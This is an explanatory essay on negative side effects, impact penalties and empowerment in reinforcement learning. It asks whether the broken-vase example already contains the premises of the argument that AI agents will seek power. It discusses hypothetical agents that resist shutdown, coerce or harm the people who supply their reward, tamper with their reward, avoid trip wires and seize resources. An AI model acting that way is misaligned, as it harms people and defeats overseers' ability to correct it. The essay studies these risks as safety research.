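# Negative side effects, impact penalties and the argument that AI agents will seek power

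## Agents, rewards and the instrumental convergence thesis

In AI safety research, a negative side effect is harm that an AI system does to its surroundings while performing a task that doesn't require that harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water because the vase is in its quickest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot loses no reward by breaking it.

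A far larger worry in the field is that a sufficiently capable AI system will permanently take control away from people. Arguments for that outcome usually rest on the premise that an agent pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources and keep itself running. The question here is whether the vase problem already contains that premise. If it does, what researchers have learned from clumsy robots in small simulated worlds also bears on catastrophe; otherwise, the premise needs other support.

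### A robot, a box and a vase

Both sides of the question use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) sets out the version most relevant here. An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions. At each time step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a numerical reward. It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The *discount factor*, written γ and between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as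 0.9 if it arrives one step from now and as 0.81 if it arrives in two.

A version of the box task needs only four states. In Start, the robot holds the box on the near side of the room. In Halfway, it is partway along the longer route around the vase. The other two states are Done with the vase broken and Done with the vase intact, and the robot gets no more reward after reaching either. From Start, it can go straight, which delivers the box at once and breaks the vase. It can go around, which takes it to Halfway, and deliver the box on its next move. It can also wait. The literature calls this a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the robot off for one step. The reward is 1 for delivering the box and 0 for everything else.

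The *optimal value* of a state, V(s), is the most discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it chooses as well as possible. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the same quantity when the agent has to begin with action a and may choose freely afterwards. Two equations tie them together:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected V of the next state)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s

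Going straight from Start has a Q-value of 1. Going around gives no immediate reward and leads to Halfway, whose optimal value is 1, so the Q-value of going around is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Waiting also has a Q-value of 0.9, since the robot can still go straight one step later. The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculations for a different reward function, which rewards delivery only if the vase survives.

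| First action from Start | Q-value, any delivery pays | Q-value, only delivery with an intact vase pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight | 1 | 0 |
| Go around | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Under the designers' careless reward function, the optimal policy goes straight and breaks the vase for a gain of 0.1. It would do so for any gain, however small. With γ = 0.99, for example, the gain falls to 0.01 and the optimal policy still goes straight. The robot goes around if the designers subtract more than 0.1 for a broken vase, but this requires them to anticipate the problem.

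The right-hand column also measures how well the robot could do at a goal it wasn't given, and going straight reduces that value to zero. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) call the optimal value for a reward function the *attainable utility* of that goal, and they base an impact penalty on changes in it.

An agent can learn these numbers as it acts. In Q-learning, a standard method that Turner and his co-authors also use, the agent keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each action it moves the relevant estimate part of the way toward a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times the highest estimate available in the new state. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and each update covers half the distance. The first delivery from Halfway raises the estimate for that action to 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.75. The next time the robot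 goes around from Start, the target for that action is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, even though the step itself earns no reward. With enough practice, the estimates settle at the values in the table.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The premise about goals in general is called the instrumental convergence thesis, and it predates the vase example. Omohundro (2007) posted *The Basic AI Drives* online in November 2007 and published it in conference proceedings the following February. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving oneself, protecting one's goals from modification, protecting oneself from harm, and acquiring resources.

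His best-known example is a chess robot, which he used in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008. If somebody switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it rates any action that allows a shutdown very low and will act to prevent one. In MDP terms, if the robot receives a reward of 1 per game and γ = 0.9, playing indefinitely is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while one game followed by shutdown is worth 1. The values are the same if the robot receives 1 per cup washed instead. Some reward functions reverse the ordering, such as one that gives a reward for every step the robot spends switched off, which is why the thesis is stated for almost all goals rather than all of them.

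Omohundro made the same argument about resources, by which he meant space, time, free energy and matter. Having more of them helps with nearly any goal, and an agent has no built-in reason to care whether it hurts anyone to get them.

The drives follow from a goal only if the system pursues that goal roughly as a maximizer would, and nothing so far shows that a real system will. Omohundro tried to show this with an argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Competitors can exploit such an agent, so a system able to examine its own design has reason to remove the flaw first. In the limit, he argued, the system acts as if it had a single scale of value, called a utility function, and maximized its expected score on that scale.

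The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that several instrumental values, meaning things worth having for the sake of something else, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. He observed that people have no drive to file their tax returns, even though filing them serves many human purposes.

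Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent agent could, for example, care only about the decimals of pi. Together, the two theses imply that such an agent could be dangerous without malice, because in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself, and humans may be both a threat and a resource.

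He hedged the thesis more than its later reputation suggests. The argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend into the future. Software that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy. Gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot easily acquire or use them, or for one that faces rivals of similar strength. But he did not think a modest goal was enough to make an agent safe. An agent whose aim is to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, provided that checking did not require it to give up anything it valued.

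*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's sentence combines. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. The chess robot's 10 against 1 supports Goal Realization, but Goal Pursuit can fail even where Goal Realization holds, because an agent may have several goals at once. Thorstad gives the example that money would serve many of his aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it.

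Later statements of the thesis sometimes overlook this gap. Turner (2022) writes in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that most objectives "are best optimized by gaining power and resources". This claim is stronger than Goal Realization, because a means can help achieve a goal and still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. If the claim is true and agents follow optimal policies, then Goal Pursuit is also true. Much of the later dispute is about whether agents follow optimal policies.

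### Low-impact agents before 2016

People who took the thesis seriously were discussing how to limit an agent's impact well before the vase example. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted *The mathematics of reduced impact*, asking for help in turning "reduced impact" into a number. In his set-up, one AI writes the source code for a second and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The first AI can then compare its forecasts of the world with and without the code getting through, and the penalty grows with the difference between them. The AI gains nothing from paperclips beyond the first thousand, so a large enough penalty always outweighs the reward for the task. Armstrong suggested comparing the worlds on a huge set of measurements, from the GDP of every country to the number of cat pictures people view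 each minute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that small disturbances spread, so an AI told to keep the world on the course it would have taken anyway would have to steer the entire world, using nanotechnology if necessary. He thought the penalty would produce "something that will exert lots and lots of power". Another commenter replied that an AI which can always do nothing, and whose task is worth at most 1, will never accept an expected penalty above 1, so the remedy is a penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for massive nanotechnology. People were thus already arguing about impact penalties and power together four years before the vase example.

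Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper that carries the date 2015 but went online later, turned the proposal into a formula:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task, again with an upper limit, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty weighs. R measures change from a baseline, which they took to be the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. One of their candidates for R sorts worlds by billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and measures the largest shift in probability across them. Another measures how much learning that the AI is on changes the expected score on any of a large set of utility functions. The second candidate is similar in spirit to the attainable-utility penalty of 2019.

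Armstrong and Levinstein were worried about cases such as a powerful AI taking over the Earth's resources to make paperclips, or shutting down the internet to filter spam. Amodei and colleagues wrote about a household accident, in which a robot knocks over a vase. They credited Armstrong's 2012 post with an informal version of the problem, but argued that researchers can study accidents productively without invoking superintelligence.

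### The order of events

Omohundro's 2008 paper and Bostrom's 2012 paper had fully stated the instrumental convergence thesis in words before the vase example appeared in 2016. Calling the side-effect work a "precursor" could therefore wrongly suggest that the fear of power-seeking AI grew out of it.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) was the first attempt to formalize the thesis mathematically. It divides a model universe into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. Resources can only widen the agent's choice of actions, so taking them from such a region without a lasting loss never lowers the utility it can reach. Indifference to the region where people live therefore gives the agent no reason to leave it alone.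 The model also predicts that agents will trade and cooperate, but only as long as they gain more that way than by taking what they want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the theorems as mathematically easy and stand by them only insofar as such simple models apply to reality. They also use the phrase "side effects" for the harm an agent does while amassing resources, which is far greater than the harm of knocking over a vase.

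A different line of formal work grew out of the side-effect problem. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. In 2019 Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in what an agent could achieve. The first version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues, appeared in December 2019, though later writers usually cite it by its 2021 date. It formally defines power in an MDP and proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The paper uses optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents and leaves the step to trained systems for later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022)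 extended the result beyond optimal agents.

Turner's dissertation, from the same year, covers both negative side effects and power-seeking. He writes that he began his doctorate wanting to understand how agents cause side effects, and that he took up the incentives for power-seeking "along the way".

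## The side-effect problem as stated in 2016

Amodei and colleagues classed the broken vase as an accident, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior that arises from the design of a machine learning system. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong and put side effects among those in which the designer wrote down the wrong objective. Maximizing such an objective does harm even with unlimited data and perfect learning, so more training would make the robot better at moving boxes but would not teach it to avoid the vase.

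The same category includes reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing the job. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The box robot does move the box where the designer wanted it, but the designer left the rest of the room out of its objective.

### Indifference to the rest of the room

If an objective covers only one aspect of a large environment, the agent's reward is the same whatever happens to the rest. Amodei and colleagues described such an objective as implicitly expressing indifference to the other aspects. An agent that optimizes it may therefore cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. In the four-state box task, the robot gained 0.1 by going straight, and would gain the same 0.1 if a sleeping cat lay in its path.

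Amodei and colleagues expected an indifferent robot's side effects to be bad on average because people have arranged the room it works in, so the room's current state may reflect what they want. A change that ignores their wishes is more likely to make things worse, though the robot could in principle tidy the room by accident. The argument is weaker where nobody chose the current state, or where people dislike it.

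A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may be impossible to list every such disruption. *Low impact*, an undated wiki article on the Alignment Forum, argues that the list has no simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training, because deciding which changes are bad depends on human values at every point. It adds that a list is likely to fail when an AI becomes able to affect something new. Amodei and colleagues hoped to avoid the list because side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting, cleaning or carrying boxes, so a single general remedy might serve many designers.

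*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sets aside superintelligence scenarios mainly for reasons of method, arguing that they could lead to imprecise speculation. Chris Olah, one of the lead authors, made the same complaint about most earlier discussion when he announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). Dario Amodei explained the choice in an interview that August, published in Conn's *Transcript* (2016). He was glad that somebody was thinking about the extreme scenarios and called his difference with those people "more tactical". He wanted researchers to be able to test a problem on a real system, find that it was partly real and partly imaginary, and test again. The paper does argue that accidents will matter more as agents interact more closely with increasingly complex surroundings and people give them more direct control.

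### Penalizing change

The most direct remedy is an *impact regularizer*, a term that lowers the agent's reward when the agent changes its environment. It should make the robot prefer the method that changes least, or limit the total change the robot can make. It should still allow some change, since moving a box is a change.

In the simplest version, the penalty is a distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state sᵢ and the starting state s₀. Suppose d counts the objects that have changed since the start. Going straight gives a distance of 2, because both the box and the vase have changed, and going around gives 1, so a modest penalty is enough to make the robot go around. But d also counts changes that the robot didn't cause. If somebody takes the vase to another room to put flowers in it, d goes up by one, and the robot can lower it by carrying the vase back. Amodei and colleagues pointed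 out that such an agent would resist all change, including the environment's natural development and the actions of other agents.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested penalizing differences between the future under the agent's policy and the future under a passive policy, such as standing still with the motors off. If somebody else moves a vase to another room, it is there in both futures, so it adds nothing to the penalty. But it is hard to define a passive policy, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The baseline could instead be a policy already known to be safe, though inefficient, which the agent would try to improve, but somebody would have to supply that policy. Later work on reachability found further problems with the choice of baseline.

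Both versions also depend on how the designer describes the state. A spinning fan stays constant if the description records only that the fan is on, but changes at every instant if the description includes the angle of the blades.

Armstrong and Levinstein worked out the comparison with inaction in much more detail, for a very powerful AI instead of an office robot. Even the smallest actions of such an AI have consequences. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and therefore tips a close election. They didn't want this to count as high impact, so they looked for measures of predictable changes. They also doubted that anyone could safely set μ, the weight of the penalty in their formula, by trial and error. A designer might start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, lower it through a million harmless steps, and find that the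 next step makes the AI dangerous without it ever having been useful. There might even be no safe setting, because news that the AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy or future AI development.

They proposed getting useful work out of such a system by deliberately permitting particular effects. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and people need to aim a laser at it. One AI, Alice, computes the horizontal coordinate and cares only about worlds in which the other AI, Bob, is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so her answer has little impact. Bob computes the vertical coordinate and cares only about worlds in which Alice is off. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits. The arrangement fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. It also points to a general weakness of measuring impact one agent at a time, which Armstrong noticed and *Low impact* describes.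 When two AIs would each take over the whole job if the other stopped, each can calculate that its own contribution makes almost no difference, even though together they change a great deal.

### Learning what to leave alone

Amodei and colleagues also proposed learning the regularizer from many tasks instead of defining it. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. If designers train the side-effect component separately from the task component, they can reuse it in a new robot. A regularizer that has proved safe on one task might also be easier to certify for the next. The approach presumably needs training tasks in which somebody has already marked the damage as bad, so designers would still have to identify some harmful side effects themselves, though fewer than if they had to list them all.

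Another group of proposals considers the people affected by side effects. Amodei and colleagues regarded side effects as a stand-in for what economists call negative externalities, or harms to others. A side effect that everyone likes need not be avoided, and an agent that understood the interests of everyone around it could tell which ones to avoid. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a person and an agent work together toward the person's goal. Amodei and colleagues judged that practical systems were still a long way from a rich enough model of people. They also suggested a "reward autoencoder", which encourages the agent to act so that an observer can easily infer its goal. They hoped that many side effects would make the goal harder to infer. That seems doubtful for the vase, since an observer can still easily infer where a robot is going when it drives straight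 through one.

Under reward uncertainty, the robot treats its reward function as possibly incomplete. In the box task, going straight is worth 1 and going around is worth 0.9. If the robot assigns a 20% chance to the true reward function deducting 1 for a broken vase, going straight is worth only 0.8 on average, so the robot goes around. If it instead considers a broken vase equally likely to add 1 or deduct 1, the two possibilities cancel and going straight is worth 1 again, so the robot goes straight and breaks the vase. Uncertainty helps only if the robot starts by assuming that changes are more often bad than good, which is why Amodei and colleagues built that assumption into the proposal. The robot also needs to know what counts as a change, which again requires a baseline.

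For a first experiment, they suggested a toy environment in which an agent moves a block among many vases, with a new arrangement in every episode and no instruction to avoid them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes something close to this. The agent moves around a small grid, earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A box stands in the way, and the short route pushes it somewhere the agent can't push it back from. A score that the agent never sees deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on a suite of such environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores. The researchers expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with the problem.

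### Penalizing influence

One remedy on the 2016 list, a penalty on influence, applies before anything has gone wrong. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room of delicate electronics. They would prefer it to leave the bucket outside, even if it has no plan to use the water there. Suppose the robot carries the bucket in, cleans elsewhere in the room and carries the bucket out again without spilling any water. A penalty on the final state of the room would be zero because nothing was damaged, but a penalty on influence would apply as soon as the robot brought the bucket in, because from then on it could ruin the electronics within a few moves. The influence penalty depends on what the agent could do, which Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments about resources also concern.

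Amodei and colleagues turned to a quantity called *empowerment* to measure influence. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment is meant to measure this preparedness without reference to a particular goal.

The definition uses *mutual information*, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, counted in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, two bits settle a choice among four, and so on. Let A be the agent's actions over the next few steps and S′ the state that results. Then the empowerment of the present state s is

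E(s) = the largest value of I(A; S′) over all the ways of choosing the actions

where I(A; S′) is the mutual information between A and S′. Engineers know this maximum as the capacity of a channel, here one that runs from the agent's actions to the environment. If the world is fully predictable, it comes to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can choose among. An agent in a locked room that can bring about 8 outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment. With a key, it might be able to bring about 64, which makes 6 bits. A button wired to nothing adds no bits, however often the agent presses it.

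Salge and colleagues define empowerment by what the agent can later sense, so an effect it will never perceive doesn't count. Amodei and colleagues use the state of the environment instead. This suits their purpose better, because a robot can do damage in a room it never sees again.

Researchers usually reward empowerment. Agents that maximize it avoid walls and pick up keys without any other reward, and Salge and colleagues observe that they also have a reason to avoid death, because it would leave them with no empowerment. Amodei and colleagues proposed subtracting empowerment from the reward instead, then explained why the idea wouldn't quite work as written.

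Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can choose among outcomes, regardless of how much those outcomes differ. Suppose an agent can either press or not press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. With two options, its actions can carry at most one bit of information about the future, and its empowerment is one bit, the same as if the button worked a desk lamp. An agent that could set each of ten coins to heads or tails would have ten bits, so a penalty on empowerment would be ten times as large for that agent as for the one that can cut the power.

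The penalty can also overstate an agent's impact. If someone in the room writes down everything the agent does, the notes are part of the environment, and a reader could reconstruct the agent's actions exactly from them. The mutual information is therefore at its maximum, and so is the penalty, even though the agent may have affected nothing but the notes.

Their last objection also involves the vase. While the vase is whole, the robot can choose between a future with an intact vase and one with a broken vase, which gives it one bit. Once the vase is broken, only one future is left, so the robot loses that bit. An agent penalized for every bit can therefore reduce its total penalty by smashing the vase now, so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later. If the penalty is 0.05 per bit per step and γ = 0.9, this reduces the discounted penalty from the next step onward by 0.45, more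 than four times the 0.1 that the robot gained in the box task by breaking the vase for speed. The robot could also have given up the option harmlessly by locking itself out of the room, but the penalty doesn't distinguish between giving up access to a thing and destroying it.

Amodei and colleagues still thought the example was encouraging, because it showed that a simple measure can capture a very general notion of influence without listing specific objects such as vases. They left the search for a better variant to others. Leike and colleagues suggested penalizing only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment, but didn't formalize the idea.

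Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make the gap between empowerment and useful power more precise by comparing a person's empowerment with how likely the person would be to achieve each of a set of possible goals. They prove that empowerment can be arbitrarily large even when the extra influence doesn't help with any goal in the set. An assistant that tries to maximize a person's empowerment may therefore choose a worse interface over one that would let the person achieve any of those goals. In simulations of random environments, empowerment and the measures that take goals into account rose and fell together, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time. The million houses example shows the opposite gap, because one bit of empowerment is enough to bring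 about either of two outcomes with certainty, however much depends on the choice.

The penalty could also make the robot worse at its task. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a version of empowerment for agents built on language models, using the text of their interactions. This version averages over what the agent does instead of taking the maximum over what it could do. It correlates strongly with how well agents perform their tasks in text games, web browsing and tool use, and the paper proposes it as a measure of general capability. The correlation suggests that a penalty strong enough to keep the bucket out of the room could also keep the robot from doing much cleaning, though a correlation across agents doesn't prove that lowering one agent's empowerment would make it worse at its job.

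## Whether the vase example contains the catastrophic premise

The argument that a capable AI system will permanently take control away from people needs more than the instrumental convergence thesis. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The objective leaves out much of what people care about.
2. The agent optimizes hard enough to sacrifice what the objective leaves out, even for small gains in reward.
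3. For most objectives, more resources and more control keep raising the reward the agent can get.
4. People hold or need those resources, and would resist losing them.
5. The agent prevails, and people can't recover what they have lost.

Premise 3 is a version of instrumental convergence. The words "keep raising" matter because a machine that could use only a little more electricity would have no reason to take everyone's. Turner and colleagues later gave premise 3 some formal support for agents that follow optimal policies, while Thorstad doubts that real agents will pursue power just because it would be useful to them.

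The best-known published version of the argument has six steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave each step a probability for the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier ones hold. The steps are that people will be able to build capable systems that make plans and understand their strategic position (65%), and will have strong incentives to do so (80%). Building such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%). Some deployed systems will then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%), this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%), and the result will be an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than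 10%. His first two steps concern technology and economics and have no counterpart among the five premises. Premises 1 to 3 are mostly reasons for believing his third step, and premises 4 and 5 bear on the last three. Carlsmith also defines misaligned behavior as unintended behavior that comes from a problem with a system's objectives, and treats misaligned power-seeking as one kind of it. By those definitions, breaking the vase is misaligned behavior but isn't power-seeking.

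### What the 2016 paper contains

The vase example covers premises 1 and 2. Amodei and colleagues wrote that designers tend to formalize "perform task X" when they should have formalized something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Premise 1 describes the gap between those two objectives, and premise 2 explains why the gap does damage. The box robot breaks the vase because it takes the best route, even when that route is only 0.1 better than the next. A robot that accepted any route worth at least 0.85 might or might not break it.

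The paper's closest example to premise 3 is the bucket of water that the cleaning robot carries into a room of electronics. Amodei and colleagues allowed that bringing the bucket might be convenient, so in this example a robot gains influence over its surroundings because that helps with its job. But they didn't argue that most jobs would give a robot a reason to gain influence. The agents that pick up keys are rewarded for influence itself, so their behavior is little evidence of whether keys would help an agent with some other reward.

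Traces of premise 4 are easier to find, mostly in the discussion of reward hacking. If the cleaning robot's reward depends on an environment free of messes, it could cheat by hiding when people are around, so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. A more serious possibility is *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with whatever produces its reward. If a person is part of that mechanism, perhaps by pressing a button to approve the work, Amodei and colleagues warned that the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They also mentioned agents that might block a human from shutting them down, which Turner and his co-authors later studied in an experiment. In all these cases a person can keep the agent from getting its reward, whereas the box robot has no such person in its way and can drive through the vase.

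On premise 5, the paper notes that systems in direct control of processes such as industrial ones can do harm that people can't necessarily correct or oversee. It also discusses agents that get into states they can't leave, though in those cases the agent itself is trapped. The passage closest to describing an agent that defeats its overseers is about "trip wires", weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system so that they can stop any agent that exploits them. Amodei and colleagues conceded that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire, avoid it, and go on doing harm that is harder to notice. In their conclusion, they described small accidents as a very concrete threat and the risk of larger ones as harder to gauge.

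A reader who already knew the catastrophic argument could therefore find part of every premise in the paper, but the behaviors the paper describes have different causes. The agent that coerces a person does so because that person gives it reward, and the task of moving boxes gives a robot no such motive.

### Scale or structure

Someone who thinks that the vase and the catastrophe differ only in scale can point to the agent's decision rule. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The equations for Q and V have no separate term for power, and they apply in the same way to a vase, a power cable and a city. Suppose the robot has to move a million boxes, and the electricity it needs would otherwise go to a hospital. Its objective includes neither patients nor vases. It takes the electricity to move more boxes, and the patients die for the same reason that the vase broke. The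 robot would still be applying the same rule if it took all the electricity on Earth.

Writers who fear a catastrophe have often described it as a "side effect". Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Bostrom used the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to describe what happens to humanity's future when an agent converts everything within reach into infrastructure for its goal.

The opposite reading starts from the fact that the robot gains nothing by breaking the vase. Going straight is worth 1 whether or not a vase is in the way, so the robot would do just as well in a room that never had one, though it would do much worse in a world that never had electricity. Breaking the vase doesn't leave the robot better equipped for its next job either. If anything, it loses an ability, because it can no longer deliver a box and leave the vase intact. The box task also contains no other agent who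 could own the vase, object to the robot's route or try to switch the robot off.

This second reading describes the example better. The hospital story depends on electricity being useful for moving boxes and on somebody else needing it. These are premises 3 and 4, which the hospital story adds to the vase example. They are claims about the world, so they can't be established by describing what the robot's objective leaves out, however detailed the description. The agent does fail to hold back for the same reason in both the vase example and the catastrophe. That reason is a large part of the argument, since a machine that could use the hospital's electricity would leave it alone if its objective gave enough weight to the patients. But an experiment in which an agent breaks vases can only be evidence for premises 1 and 2.

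The gap between the readings narrows if somebody tries to protect the vase. Suppose the detour is lengthened to three moves in all, so that with γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.81. The owner puts a barrier across the straight route, and the robot can push it aside in one move. Pushing the barrier aside and then going straight is worth 0.9, so the robot does that. Although it has no reason to break the vase as such, it now has a reason to defeat the owner's precaution, which creates a small conflict with a person without premise 3.

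The conflict stays small because the robot gains so little reward by winning it. If the barrier took three moves to shift, going straight afterwards would be worth only about 0.73, and the robot would take the detour. The robot would have a reason to fight people over everything they own only if something like premise 3 were true.

### By-products and means

One way to test for the difference between the vase and the electricity is to imagine that the agent does exactly what it would have done, but the harm somehow fails to happen. The harm was a *by-product* if the agent's expected reward stays the same, and a *means* if it falls. Philosophers use similar tests in discussing the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming somebody as a means can be wrong even when causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect would be permissible.

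The distinction has a more practical use in predicting what an agent will do. If someone moves the vase to a shelf, the box robot won't go after it. An agent that needs to cause the harm will look for its victim and try to get around protections that would have been enough for the vase.

Amodei and colleagues hoped that work on side effects would prevent or limit "incidental harm", which suggests that they had by-products in mind. They also proposed "variable indifference" as a possible remedy for reward hacking. Designers would arrange for an agent to optimize some things without trying to influence others, such as its own reward function and human behavior. Indifference can be a remedy here even though it causes the trouble in the vase example. An agent with variable indifference to people wouldn't manipulate or hurt them as a means to its reward, but it could still run them over, because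 it would have no reason to steer around them. Amodei and colleagues suspected that the two problems were connected, and a designer would presumably have to solve both.

Some cases are harder to classify than the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so the breaking is a means. It isn't a side effect, because the task requires it and nobody minds. The robot also gains no lasting advantage from breaking an egg, so an agent can do damage as a means without seeking power.

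Suppose the kitchen has no eggs and the robot takes the neighbor's. Taking them is a means to making the omelette, but the neighbor's ruined breakfast is a by-product, because the omelette would be just as good if the neighbor had another box of eggs. Taking resources from people usually involves both a means and a by-product, so it fits both readings, one based on the loss and the other on the taking.

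Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave two examples in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), one in which the harm is a means to the goal and one in which it is a side effect. In the first, people ask a machine to cure cancer. Within hours it has read the medical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumor, because that is the fastest way to test them all. The tumors are a means, since the trials couldn't happen without them. But hardly any other goal would call for giving people tumors, so the tumors don't illustrate instrumental convergence. The control over everyone's body that the machine would need to cause them is a better candidate.

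In Russell's other example, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a fast-acting catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. The oceans would have recovered just as well without the loss of oxygen. As in the vase example, the harm is a side effect, but here it kills the whole human population. This is the best evidence for the view that the two problems differ only in scale. Premises 1 and 2 can lead to catastrophe without any struggle for power if somebody gives a careless optimizer the ability to change the atmosphere. Premise 3 matters because it would explain how a system that started as a cleaning robot could gain that ability.

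An example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, includes both means and by-products. According to Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Minsky suggested that a program asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The metal, land and electricity are means. If people then starve because the farmland is gone, their deaths are a by-product, since the machine would lose nothing if they could live without food. If people try to cut the power, stopping them becomes a means to finishing the task.

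The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*, distinguished two kinds of harm that serve as means. Harm is opportunistic when the agent benefits from the victim's presence, as Russell's cancer machine does, and eliminative when the agent only wants an obstacle gone. Minsky's machine would do eliminative harm to anyone who tried to cut the power, but would have no reason to if nobody interfered. Premise 4 is therefore separate from the other premises, because how much eliminative harm the machine has reason to do depends on how people respond.

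Yudkowsky combined several of these ideas in an often-quoted remark in a 2008 paper. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. The box robot would also neither hate nor love the vase, but it has no use for the pieces.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which check proofs by computer, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof shows that the problem didn't need a planet's worth of computers, but it doesn't test Minsky's scenario, in which the machine has no other goal and is free to take anything that would raise its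 chances of solving the problem.

### Whether moving one box is a safe goal

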